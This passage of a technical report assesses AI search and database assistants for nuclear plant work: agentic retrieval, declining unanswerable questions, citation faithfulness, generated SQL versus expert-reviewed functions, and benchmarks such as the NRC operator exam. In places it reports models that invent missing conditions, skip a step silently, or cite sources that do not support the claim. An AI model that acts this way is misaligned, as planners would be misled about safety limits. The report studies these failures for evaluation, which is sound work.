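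ΔU is the agent's estimate of the gain in usefulness, ΔT is the extra time, and ΔC is the extra cost. The two λ weights express how much the operator minds the extra time and cost. If a full reading would take 2 seconds and cost 3 cents, and the weights are 0.02 for each second and 0.01 for each cent, the right-hand side is 0.07. The agent then reads the document only if ΔU is greater than 0.07.

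The agent has to estimate the gain from reading a document before it reads it, and it may answer without making that estimate. The algorithm that de Costa and colleagues published for their third design first checks whether the retrieved chunks already suffice, and answers at once if they do. "72 hours" looks sufficient, so the agent could stop without reading the rest of the specification. The algorithm also takes candidate documents one at a time and stops at the first that seems to settle the question. If an old handbook gets past the filter and comes up first, the agent may never compare it with the current specification. For questions about limits, a plant could require a full reading of the governing specification.

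The third design adds a research plan, helper agents for parts of the task, and the ability to write code for searching and calculating. De Costa and colleagues sampled 14 runs and report that all six rate-case runs succeeded, but they do not define success. Runs took between 25 and 223 seconds, with a median of 92. The logs show 67 chunk searches and seven full readings, which took 0.7 to 12.1 seconds each. These counts support the claim that the system mostly searches and seldom reads whole documents. They are little evidence of accuracy, because the company has not run the three designs on the same questions. The paper also describes complex tasks that typically last 10 to 20 minutes, far longer than any of the timed runs.

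Other studies have measured gains from repeated search. With *AgenticRAG* (2026), the share of relevant documents that came first in the results rose from 8.4% to 49.6% on a difficult benchmark, using 2.6 times as many tokens. On long financial filings, it answered 92% of questions correctly but used 7.8 times as many tokens as a single search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that neither agents nor fixed pipelines were better overall. Agents were better at rephrasing questions, while a fixed pipeline with re-ranking was better at picking out the most useful documents. The agents cost up to 3.6 times as much.

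### The price of repeated search

Agents make it difficult for a plant to reproduce a bad answer it is investigating, because the same question can lead the agent to different pages on different runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) asked a working assistant for Adobe's product manuals 739 questions, ten times each. The agent found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%.

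They also compared the agent with a system that searches only once:

| Measure | Single search | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Right page retrieved | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| Claims correct | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Claims supported by the retrieved documents | 95.7% | 82.9% |
| Completeness of the answer | 74.4% | 97.0% |

The agent's answers covered much more of each question but contained more unsupported claims. A language model graded the last three rows without a check against human graders, so small differences mean little, but the fall of almost 13 points in support is harder to dismiss.

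Most of the variation in answers between runs began with the search. The most common cause was a difference in how many searches the agent launched at the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing such choices in advance, though they have not tested the effect. This would not remove all the variation, because in 185 of about 33,000 pairs of runs, the answers contradicted each other even though the agent had followed the same steps and retrieved the same material.

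Longer searches can also make the citations worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had agents write research reports from the open web. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited facts that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. *SoK* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which later searches build on an unsupported claim from an early step. Few plant questions need 150 calls, but a review of a pump's whole history might need dozens.

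To audit an agent's answer, a plant would have to keep every query, result and intermediate summary. This is especially important in Ontario Power Generation's third design, because each helper returns only a summary to the main agent. If a helper read the exception and left it out of its summary, the main agent's record would not include it.

### When the records hold no answer

Embedding search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so it returns something even when the files contain nothing relevant. Suppose a planner asks how soon new bearings need their first inspection, but nobody has added the manufacturer's manual for them to the index. The nearest match is the manual for the old bearings, and the model may well answer from that and cite it accurately.

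*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) explains many such failures as the model answering a different question from the one the user asked. In this case, it answered the one about the old bearings. Missing details cause a similar problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies, one of which found that leading models often fail to decline unanswerable questions. The other found that some models trained by reinforcement learning invent a missing condition and answer confidently. If the planner doesn't mention the steam supplies, a model may assume that both are available.

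Developers often rely only on an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the passages don't contain enough information to answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports that four closely related models, given the same instruction and passages, declined between 15% and 52% of questions. The instruction alone therefore doesn't set a dependable threshold for declining, and a plant would need to test it again after every change of model.

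Checking the evidence in a separate step before answering is more promising. The Chinese system writes an answer only if the documents that remain after filtering fit the question's date and scope. Wang and colleagues included 13 questions that the files could answer only in part. Their system separated the supported part from the rest in 11 of them, and the Google service did so in 6. The sample is small, and every question had at least one relevant source, so the result doesn't show how often the system would decline a question that the files can't answer.

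When Ontario Power Generation's algorithm runs out of options, it answers from its first search and marks the answer as uncertain instead of declining to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) grades an answer with a strong enough caveat as an abstention. For the planner, though, an answer with a caveat differs from no answer, because the number in "72 hours, low confidence" can end up in a schedule without its warning.

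Abstention also doesn't prevent an answer based on the old handbook page, because a system that checks only whether it has enough evidence will still give that answer.

### Citations that do not support the sentence

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model's citations reflect the passages it used by copying four words from its answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On questions based on Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of the ordinary model's citations switched to the altered passage, and extra training to find correct answers did not help. The models were small by current standards. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the inner workings of another small model and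 found that its citations depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Such cues may not distinguish the specifications for Unit 1 from those for Unit 2, because the two share nearly all their names.

Larger models also cite poorly in some settings. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Onweller and colleagues compared 14 models. The leading models' links nearly always worked and led to relevant pages, but those pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts. Both studies set open-ended research tasks, which are harder than looking up one limit. On nuclear regulatory documents, *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) found that 38 of 200 answers were judged correct even though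 a reviewer could not fully verify them from the retrieved evidence.

Sometimes a claim has support, but the answer cites the wrong source for it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found many claims that were supported by another source cited in the same answer, or by a search result that the answer never cited. A planner who clicks the link and finds no support can't tell whether the claim was miscited or invented.

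The usual remedy is to have a second model compare each sentence with its source. This should catch citations to irrelevant sources, such as the cartoon, but it is less reliable when a source is relevant but too weak to support the sentence. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 198 pairs of claims, one that the source justified and one slightly too strong. In one pair, the source gave a figure of about 1.5 to 2.0 and the stronger claim gave 2.0. The models failed to rate the justified claim higher in 47.2% of tests, or 24.5% when instructed to consider the strength of the evidence specifically. These cases were deliberately hard, but similar ones arise at plants. The NRC's template allows 24 or 48 hours for the combined fault, depending on the plant's design, so it would not fully support an answer of "48 hours".

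Checking an answer sentence by sentence also can't reveal what it leaves out. The cited chunk fully supports "72 hours", but a checker needs the whole specification, not just that chunk, to detect the missing exception.

The comparison also doesn't reveal that a source is out of date, unless the checker has a list of current revisions. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, using internet standards that newer ones had replaced. With a correct list, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that 24 replaced standards appeared to be in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 from the two documents alone, but it caught only one with the faulty list. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When warned that the list might be incomplete, both models recovered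 most of the lost catches but also wrongly flagged more documents that were still valid.

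## How can a model answer from a plant database without writing the query itself?

Answering a question such as "How many work orders are open on Unit 2's auxiliary feedwater pumps?" requires a database query. Ontario Power Generation compared two ways of producing one. In NL-to-SQL, the language model writes the query. In function calling, the model picks a query that experts have already approved and fills in details such as the unit.

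### A query that runs and counts the wrong thing

Suppose Unit 2's maintenance database holds these five work orders for the pumps:

| Work order | Pump | Status | Completion date | Tasks | Parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5101 | Motor-driven A | In progress | None | 2 | 1 |
| 5102 | Motor-driven A | Closed | 3 March | 1 | 1 |
| 5103 | Motor-driven B | Waiting for parts | None | 3 | 1 |
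| 5104 | Turbine-driven | Cancelled | None | 1 | 0 |
| 5105 | Turbine-driven | Planned | None | 1 | 0 |

The plant counts an order as open until someone closes or cancels it, so three are open. A model could write any of these queries:

| What the query does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Counts orders that are neither closed nor cancelled | 3 |
| Leaves out the status filter | 5 |
| Treats an order as open if it has no completion date | 4 |
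| Filters by status, but joins the task table and counts the rows | 6 |
| Filters by status, but joins the parts table | 2 |

A join matches rows from two tables, here by work order number. Order 5101 has two tasks, so it appears twice after a join with the task table, and 5103 appears three times. Order 5105 needs no parts, so a join with the parts table drops it.

All five queries run without an error, and none of the answers looks odd. The answer "2" is probably the most dangerous, because it leaves out the order for the planned job on the turbine-driven pump. A planner who doesn't know about that job might schedule new bearings for a motor-driven pump in the same week, and Unit 2's licence allows no time at power with those two trains out of service.

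This is the query that returns 6:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM work_orders w JOIN tasks t ON t.wo_no = w.wo_no
WHERE w.unit = 2 AND w.system = 'AFW'
  AND w.status NOT IN ('CLOSED', 'CANCELLED');
```

Replacing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT w.wo_no)` would return 3. A planner who can't read SQL has no way to spot the difference.

*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a tool that automatically checks generated queries against the live structure of an Oracle database. The tool removed nearly all the invented table and column names, but 174 queries still ran and returned the wrong result. An estimated 60–70% of these grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level, 15–20% used a wrong join, and 15–20% dropped or reversed a filter.

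Knowing SQL may not be enough protection either. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 12 questions to each of 20 people who knew SQL. Half used a tool in which GPT-4o wrote the queries, and half wrote their own. The tool's users were 31% faster per question but got 46% right, against 64% for the others. The sample is too small to confirm the difference in accuracy (p = 0.08). Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally.

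Plant databases make this harder because staff have modified them piecemeal for decades. For example, the model can't infer from a column's name whether an old status code also means "closed".

### Experts write the queries and the model chooses

*Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) describes Ontario Power Generation's alternative, which answers questions about work orders, maintenance schedules, catalogue numbers and similar records. It uses a library of functions, each holding a prepared SQL query with blanks for values such as a date or an equipment number. NL-to-SQL tools can draft the queries, but experts who can read SQL review and optimise them before anyone uses them.

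When the planner asks about Unit 2's pumps, a main agent passes the question to a sub-agent that handles only work orders. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions. The sub-agent picks a function, perhaps one called `count_open_work_orders`, and supplies the unit and the system. The software runs the reviewed query, and the model turns the result into a sentence. Only sub-agents can call functions that run SQL.

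Dividing the library between sub-agents also gives each one fewer functions to choose from. De Costa and colleagues cite research in which models chose less well when they had more than 20 to 25 functions. In one set of trials, cutting the number from 46 to 19 clearly improved the models' choices.

The software checks the type of every parameter with Pydantic, a Python library. If a function needs a whole number and the model supplies text, the check fails and the system tries again. OpenAI's structured output mode prevents many such errors through constrained decoding. It converts the required format into a grammar and, at each step, sets to zero the probability of any token that would break the grammar.

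Suppose the model is filling in the blank for the unit and gives "2" a probability of 0.6, "1" a probability of 0.1, and the word "two" a probability of 0.3. The grammar allows only digits, so it rules out the word. This raises the probability of "2" to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, and that of "1" to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If the software samples from these, the output will always be a whole number, but one time in seven it will be "1", the wrong unit.

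The agents keep a history of the exchange, so after a poor choice a sub-agent can try another function, or the main agent another sub-agent. A limit on retries stops the system from searching forever for a function that doesn't exist. The software logs the question, each function call and its result, and the final answer. If the planner later doubts a count, an engineer can look up which function ran and with which parameters.

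### Acronyms, wrong turns and chains

Plant staff ask questions in a vocabulary that a general model may not know. In one example from the study, the user asks for all the work requests (WRs) against equipment labelled 056-SG2 "which caused a SDNMDI or TLOR on the SG bank". Even short acronyms can be ambiguous, since "SG" could stand for a steam generator or a standby generator. If the model guesses wrong, the correct function will still return accurate data, but about a different machine.

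Adding definitions to the model's instructions helps up to a point, but too many distract it. Attaching definitions to individual functions means maintaining many copies of the same text and sending more text to the model. The company was building a database of its acronyms. De Costa and colleagues suggested training a model on the plant's jargon in future work.

The second example is "how many work orders are filed against SG2". Because SG2 is equipment, the main agent may send the question to the equipment agent instead of the work order agent. If it does, the equipment agent finds no data and the main agent tries again.

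That recovery works only because the wrong agent finds nothing. If it had a function that counted something similar, such as work requests, it would return a number and the system would not retry. An empty result can also be correct, because some pumps have no open work orders. The system therefore has to report to the planner whether no records match or the function can't answer the question.

A third question, how many bearings are in stock for a piece of equipment, requires several function calls in a row. The stock function needs a part number, but the user gives only an equipment number. The system would have to fetch the equipment's list of materials, find the bearing on it, and look up that part's stock. The 2025 version could not do this, and its developers planned to add a reasoning model that would work out the steps first.

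A chain also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it got each of the three steps right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole chain right about 86% of the time (0.95³). A pump may have several kinds of bearing, and the stock figure for the wrong kind would look just as convincing.

### Experts found a difference that the automatic scores missed

The NL-to-SQL system in the comparison was a strong baseline. It identified what the user wanted, searched for similar example queries, and reused one if it matched closely. Otherwise it wrote a new query, and a validation agent corrected any wrong table or field names before the query ran. Both systems used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain the difference between them.

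A language model scored the answers on three measures:

| Measure | What the answer is compared with | NL-to-SQL | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | The question | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| Relevance | The question and the query results | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Faithfulness | The query results | 4.36 | 4.40 |

The two designs are almost equal on these figures. Subject experts then scored the answers for correctness from 0 to 5 against human-prepared answers, and found function calling clearly better. The NL-to-SQL system often gave entirely wrong answers, while the function-calling system was consistently correct or partly correct.

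The automatic scores did not show this because none of them measures whether the answer is correct. Suppose the faulty join returns 6 and the model writes "There are six open work orders." The sentence answers the question and matches the query result, so it should score high on all three measures. A system that retrieves nothing and accurately says so should also score well. GPT-4o wrote the final answers in both systems, so the scores mainly reflected how well it described whatever the database returned.

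It is harder to tell how large the advantage was. The study's text doesn't give the number of questions, and the average correctness scores appear only in a chart. The text also doesn't state whether the experts knew which system had produced each answer, or whether the library had a function for every test question. A library that covered every question would have favoured function calling.

The scale also hides the difference between a wrong answer and a missing one, because both score 0.

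### What reviewed SQL does not prevent

*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) tested fixed functions on a public sample database for a film-rental shop. Four small models attempted 17 tasks, three times each. They got 33% of the attempts fully right when they wrote their own SQL, and 85% with functions designed for the shop's business. With simple functions that mostly fetched rows from the tables, they got only 31% fully right.

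The difference arose largely because the well-designed functions contained the full business rules, while the simple ones left the model to work them out. For example, a query for overdue rentals has to compare the rental date and the permitted rental period with today's date. Models writing SQL often checked only whether the return date was blank, much like the query that treats every work order without a completion date as open.

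Bogliolo developed the functions and the scoring against the same 17 tasks, which favours the functions. He also notes that larger models might narrow the gap. The functions didn't improve the average score on one task, which asked for the rental history of a customer who doesn't exist. All three designs averaged 0.667 on it.

The model still has to choose the function and its parameters. A type check accepts both "Unit 1" and "Unit 2", so it can't catch a request for the wrong unit. It also accepts any valid date, so it can't catch a wrong one when the planner asks for work orders opened "since the last outage". *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, on 3,000 requests in Chinese. Of these, 500 were designed to trigger a call the model should not make. The study also counted wrong dates as a separate kind of parameter error.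 The five models had different patterns of failure, so a plant would need to test the model it plans to use.

The model may also mishandle questions that no function in the library can answer. Suppose the planner asks how many orders have been waiting for parts for more than 90 days, but the library only has a function that counts all open orders. The model should decline, but it may call that function and present the total as the answer.

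*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested what small models do when a function they need is missing. One model, xLAM-2-8b, tried to call the missing function in 92.3% of the 78 failures examined. At a plant, such a call would fail because there would be no function to run. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was asked to fill a car with fuel and start the engine. It had no fuelling function, so it skipped that step and started the engine without refusing. Skipping a step is the worse failure for a planner, who could ask for open orders and overdue tests and get an answer that covers only the orders.

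The reviewed SQL can still be wrong, and running it on one set of data may not reveal the error. If the table had not included the cancelled order, 5104, the query that relies on blank completion dates would also have returned 3. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports that checking queries only by their results had an average false positive rate of 32.8%, meaning it passed many wrong queries. Reviewers therefore need to read the SQL and test it on data that include cancelled orders, orders with several tasks and orders with no parts. An error they miss will repeat for every user, although a single correction fixes it for everyone.

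A plant can make the remaining errors easier to spot by displaying the function and its parameters in plain words. If the screen shows "Open work orders, Unit 2, auxiliary feedwater, excluding closed and cancelled: 3", the planner can notice a wrong unit without reading any SQL.

### Forty years of inconsistent names

The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California, had a similar problem with old data. Each reading or setting on its equipment has a named channel in the control system, and operators have to find the right one. In *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, Hellert, Agladze and colleagues (2025) first gave a language model tools to search the channel database directly with SQL-like queries. The names had grown inconsistent over 40 years, and many descriptions were missing or out of date, so the model ran many overlapping searches. These cost about $1 and took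 10 to 20 seconds per question. The answers were "often reasonable", but the team judged the system too inefficient and fragile for regular use.

The accelerator already had software that arranged about 10,000 of its most important channels in a tree with standard names. In the next design, the model could explore this tree only through seven fixed tools. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, this design reached 93% accuracy on 104 questions developed with 15 accelerator physicists. The model could still return the wrong channel, but not one that didn't exist.

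Hellert and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the direct search, so their results show lower cost and faster answers but not how much the answers improved. The second design also changed both the tools and the data behind them. Their work at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Channel names there follow a fixed pattern, and a model with tools for searching those names directly found the right channel for 58 of 60 questions. A plant might therefore get some of the benefit by giving the model clean, clearly labelled tables, even if the model still writes its own SQL.

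### Have better models removed the need for fixed functions?

Models have become much better at SQL since Ontario Power Generation ran its comparison. On the leaderboard for XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which uses large business databases, GPT-4o scores about 13% with the lab's own basic agent. The best system in a 2026 version of the table scores about 90%. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported that Google's system scored 80% on BIRD, another widely used benchmark. Zhu and Choi trained a model that scored 93% on a corrected version of BIRD, matching the estimated score of human experts.

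These results weaken the 2025 study as evidence for fixed functions. Its NL-to-SQL system used a model much weaker than current ones, and a rerun with a current model could show a much smaller gap.

However, the benchmarks themselves contain errors. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a standard subset of BIRD and in 62.8% of the Spider 2.0 examples with public reference queries. XLANG Lab has updated the Spider 2.0 queries since the version they examined. When they corrected 100 BIRD questions, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh to first among the 16 systems they tested. Benchmark errors can therefore make a good system look worse than it is, so a plant can't rely on the rankings to choose a product.

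High benchmark scores also don't transfer reliably to specialised databases. In *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026), six systems scored 11 to 25 percentage points lower on a clinical database than on corrected BIRD questions. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents adapted small models to a company's own database. The version with the best BIRD score still produced invalid SQL for 13 of 100 real questions.

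Performance was far worse on questions that depend on an organisation's private rules. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 such questions in *EntSQL*, from business areas such as finance and human resources. The best system, Claude Code, got 6.8% right with only the question and the database structure, 15.9% with a long document explaining the rules, and 21.4% with just the relevant rules. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts who had the relevant rules got 84.0%, against 20.3% for Claude Code. The models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but even the experts got only 33.5% without the rules, so skill in SQL could not make up for missing knowledge of the business. A plant's definition of an open work order is a rule of this kind.

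Current models also choose between interpretations of an ambiguous question without telling the user. For example, "open" work orders could include those whose work is finished but whose paperwork is not. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 204 requests that had two reasonable interpretations. The models could usually compute the answer for either interpretation when asked for it specifically. When the request was ambiguous, they returned both answers in only 15% to 58% of the cases where they could compute both.

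When a question in the BIRD or Spider benchmarks doesn't specify whether to count rows or distinct items after a join, only 8.6% of the reference answers count distinct items. A model tuned to match those answers could learn to count rows and report six open work orders when there are only three.

Xu and colleagues had the software first decide whether a request was ambiguous and then answer each interpretation separately. The share of ambiguous requests answered under every interpretation rose by 29 to 63 percentage points. A fixed function instead uses one interpretation chosen in advance, and the description given to the planner can include a definition of what the function counts.

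Fixed functions are still the better choice for recurring questions whose answers feed into work on safety equipment, because an expert can check each rule before anyone relies on it. Generated SQL suits one-off questions from analysts who can read the query and know the data. Better models also reduce the main drawback of fixed functions, the work of building and maintaining the library. When planners start asking a question the library doesn't cover, a model can draft a new function for experts to review.

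## How accurate are these systems on nuclear material?

A planner needs to know how often an assistant's answer is right for the unit and date in question. Published tests on nuclear material rarely measure this, and most measure something narrower, such as whether a search finds useful pages or how much nuclear engineering a model knows. One exception is Ontario Power Generation's comparison of database methods, in which experts marked the answers for correctness.

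### What the scores measure

Suppose the planner at Unit 2 asks three questions, and a reviewer judges the first five passages that each search returns:

| Question | Positions of the relevant passages | Precision at five | Reciprocal rank | Citation accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long may one auxiliary feedwater train be out of service? | 1 and 3 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/1 = 1.00 | Yes |
| Which procedure covers the pump's bearings? | 2, 3 and 4 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/2 = 0.50 | Yes |
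| Has this pump tripped before? | 4 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/4 = 0.25 | No |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Precision at five is the share of the first five passages that are relevant. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is its average over all questions. The citation-grounded rate is the share of answers whose sources a reviewer accepts as support.

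A system can score well on all three and still give the planner the wrong limit, because the old handbook page would count as relevant and support the answer "seven days".

Precision doesn't measure what the search missed. If the pump has tripped three times and the search finds only one report, the two missing reports don't lower the score. They would lower recall, the share of all relevant records that the search finds, but to calculate it someone first has to compile a full list of those records.

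### The Ontario pilot

Mercier and colleagues used these measures in their pilot of Ontario Power Generation's asset management assistant. The test had 30 prompts: eight about finding database tables, seven about what fields mean, seven about finding the right screen in the software, and eight about procedures. Typical questions were which table stores engineering work requests and how to create a material request. For comparison, staff searched the same sources by hand. Nine people did the timed tasks and rated their experience.

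| Measure | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at five | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| MRR | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Citation-grounded rate | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Correct screen found | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Tasks finished without an expert's help | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Failed or abstained | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Median task time | 14.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| User confidence, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Every measure improved with the assistant, but none of the five rate comparisons that Mercier and colleagues tested was significant at the usual 5% level. For citations, 12 of 20 results were acceptable by hand and 16 of 20 were acceptable with the assistant, which gives a p-value of 0.168. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six. The other p-values ranged from 0.096 to 0.317.

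Twenty answers also leave the assistant's own rate uncertain. Mercier and colleagues give confidence bounds of 70% and 90% for its citation-grounded rate. The Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples, produces a wider range at the 95% level:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval for the assistant's true rate runs from about 58% to 92%.

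Readers can't recompute the reported rates from the published counts. A rate based on 20 yes-or-no results must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 0.62 or 0.79. Mercier and colleagues explain that they did not have the raw paired observations for the final paper, and that the counts come from subsets that mirror the reported rates.

Even so, the search probably did improve. The precision test used only 50 results for each method, although 30 prompts with five results each would yield 150. The same rates over 150 results would give a p-value of about 0.004. That figure is too low, because results from the same search tend to be good or bad together, but the pilot still seems to have been too small to show whether the assistant helped.

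Mercier and colleagues consider the shorter task time the strongest practical effect. The assistant's median response took 8.3 seconds, so people must have spent most of the remaining 8.3 minutes reading, checking and using the software. Some of the time saved came from ordinary code that turns screen names into links. The gains were largest on tasks that required people to both interpret something and find a screen. Familiarity may also have helped, since both methods used the same prompts.

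The "failed or abstained" rate is hard to interpret because it combines unusable answers with deliberate refusals. A lower rate could mean that the assistant gave fewer unusable answers, which would be an improvement, or that it had started to answer questions it should have declined.

Users' confidence rose to 4.0 out of 5 even though reviewers rejected the sources of about one answer in five. The pilot doesn't show whether users noticed the problem with those answers. It also reports a score for finding the right screen, but none for overall correctness. Users will usually notice at once that they have opened the wrong screen, but not that a time limit is wrong.

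### A model sits the operators' examination

An assistant also needs enough engineering knowledge to understand the passages it finds. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) tested models for this knowledge with the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a 50-question multiple-choice test that the NRC set for would-be reactor operators until 2021. They used the 14 exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, half for pressurised-water reactors and half for boiling-water reactors. The NRC had deleted three questions, which left 697. The pass mark is 80%, with no rounding up.

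The model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters that anyone can download and run on one powerful workstation. Hwang and colleagues chose it because many utilities cannot send plant documents to an outside service. Without help, it answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and did not pass any of the papers.

They then tried two remedies. For retrieval, they ran a keyword search over seven volumes of US Department of Energy training handbooks and gave the model the four best passages with each question. For fine-tuning, which means further training on specialised material, they used 3,577 other questions from the NRC's question banks. They gave a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the correct answers and had it write an explanation for each question.

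| Version | Questions right | Papers passed, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.94% | 0 |
| Original model, retrieval with fixed-length chunks | 62.27% | 0 |
| Original model, retrieval with chunks split at headings | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned model, retrieval with fixed-length chunks | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned model, retrieval with chunks split at headings | 77.62% | 5 |

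Fine-tuning had the larger effect, adding 23.7 points without retrieval. Retrieval with fixed-length chunks added 10.3 points to the original model but only 4.2 to the fine-tuned one, for a combined gain of 27.8. The fine-tuned model had apparently already learned much of what the handbooks contain from the practice questions.

Those 4.2 points doubled the number of papers passed, from four to eight, because many scores were close to the pass mark. On a 50-question paper, one more correct answer adds two points. The 95% interval for the best version's accuracy runs from 76.6% to 82.6%, so its true accuracy could be above or below 80%. Hwang and colleagues remark that nobody would call a person who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

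The multiple-choice format also raises the model's score. If the model could answer a share k of the questions and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, its accuracy would be k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 79.77% would then mean that it could answer about 73% without guessing. The search also benefited from having all four possible answers in each query, which a planner can't supply.

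### What the averages hide

The original model did better when the handbooks were split at headings, but after fine-tuning it did better with fixed-length chunks. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the original model needed a full explanation, while the trained one needed only a particular fact. The differences are about two points and each trained version comes from a single training run, so they could be due to chance. A plant would still be wise to retest its chunking after changing models.

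The team also fine-tuned two versions with retrieved passages in the training examples, to help them cope with imperfect searches. Both scored more than two points below the ordinary fine-tuned model with the same retrieval. The explanations used in training drew on passages from a different search, so they may sometimes have stated facts missing from the passages the model saw. If this caused the lower scores, the training rewarded the model for making statements that its sources didn't support. Hwang and colleagues have not yet tested whether it did.

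Questions with diagrams followed a different pattern from the rest:

| Version | Text-only questions | Questions with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.24% | 71.32% |
| Original model, retrieval with fixed-length chunks | 62.21% | 62.50% |
| Fine-tuned model | 78.07% | 65.44% |
| Fine-tuned model, retrieval with fixed-length chunks | 82.53% | 68.38% |

Fine-tuning raised the score on text-only questions by almost 31 points but lowered it by about 6 on questions with figures. Fixed-length retrieval, which supplied only text, also lowered the original model's score on questions with figures. There were only 136 questions with figures, so the exact size of both drops is uncertain. Still, a plant that judged a system by its average score could miss that it had become worse at reading drawings.

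Gaps in the training questions can also go unnoticed. On the boiling-water reactor exam from March 2015, the original model scored 48%, close to its average for that reactor type. The best fine-tuned version scored 68%, more than 11 points below its average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the exam covered topics that were scarce in the training questions, and warn that a deployed assistant would not sound less confident on such topics.

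The fine-tuned scores may be somewhat high because the NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each examination from its question banks. Hwang and colleagues removed exact copies of examination questions from the training set, then looked for near-copies of the 124 questions that had no exact match. When they excluded the 93 that most resembled a training question, the best version's accuracy hardly changed, at 79.80%. They did not run this check on the other 573 questions, and similar versions of those may have remained in the training set.

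### What the examination leaves out

The examination covers components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, but not site-specific rules, technical specifications or emergency operating procedures. A model could therefore get every question right without knowing that Unit 2's limit is 72 hours. Human candidates also have to pass an operating test and a separate written examination on the particular plant.

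Fine-tuning may help less with plant records than with thermodynamics, because procedures and licence conditions change between outages. De Costa and colleagues chose retrieval over fine-tuning for Ontario Power Generation's regulatory filings partly because a fine-tuned model's knowledge stays fixed while the documents keep changing. If an assistant had been trained on Unit 2's old seven-day limit, updating the search index would not remove that number from the model.

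The examination also doesn't test whether the model used the passages it received, because a model gets the same mark whether it remembers the answer or finds it in the passages. Hwang and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were faithful to the passages or contained invented statements.

Their study shows what a utility can achieve with a model it hosts itself. The team tested only one model, a fairly small one, so the results don't show how the strongest models would score. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write the training explanations but did not give it the examination.

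### Larger models on textbook questions

Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues (2026), in *NuclearQAv2*, tested nine models at Los Alamos National Laboratory on 1,239 questions from a nuclear engineering textbook. An earlier benchmark, NuclearQA, had 100 questions and relied on experts to grade the answers. The new one grades them automatically. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | True or false (750) | Numerical (206) | Short answer (283) | All |
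|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.9% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 82.3% | 78.4% |
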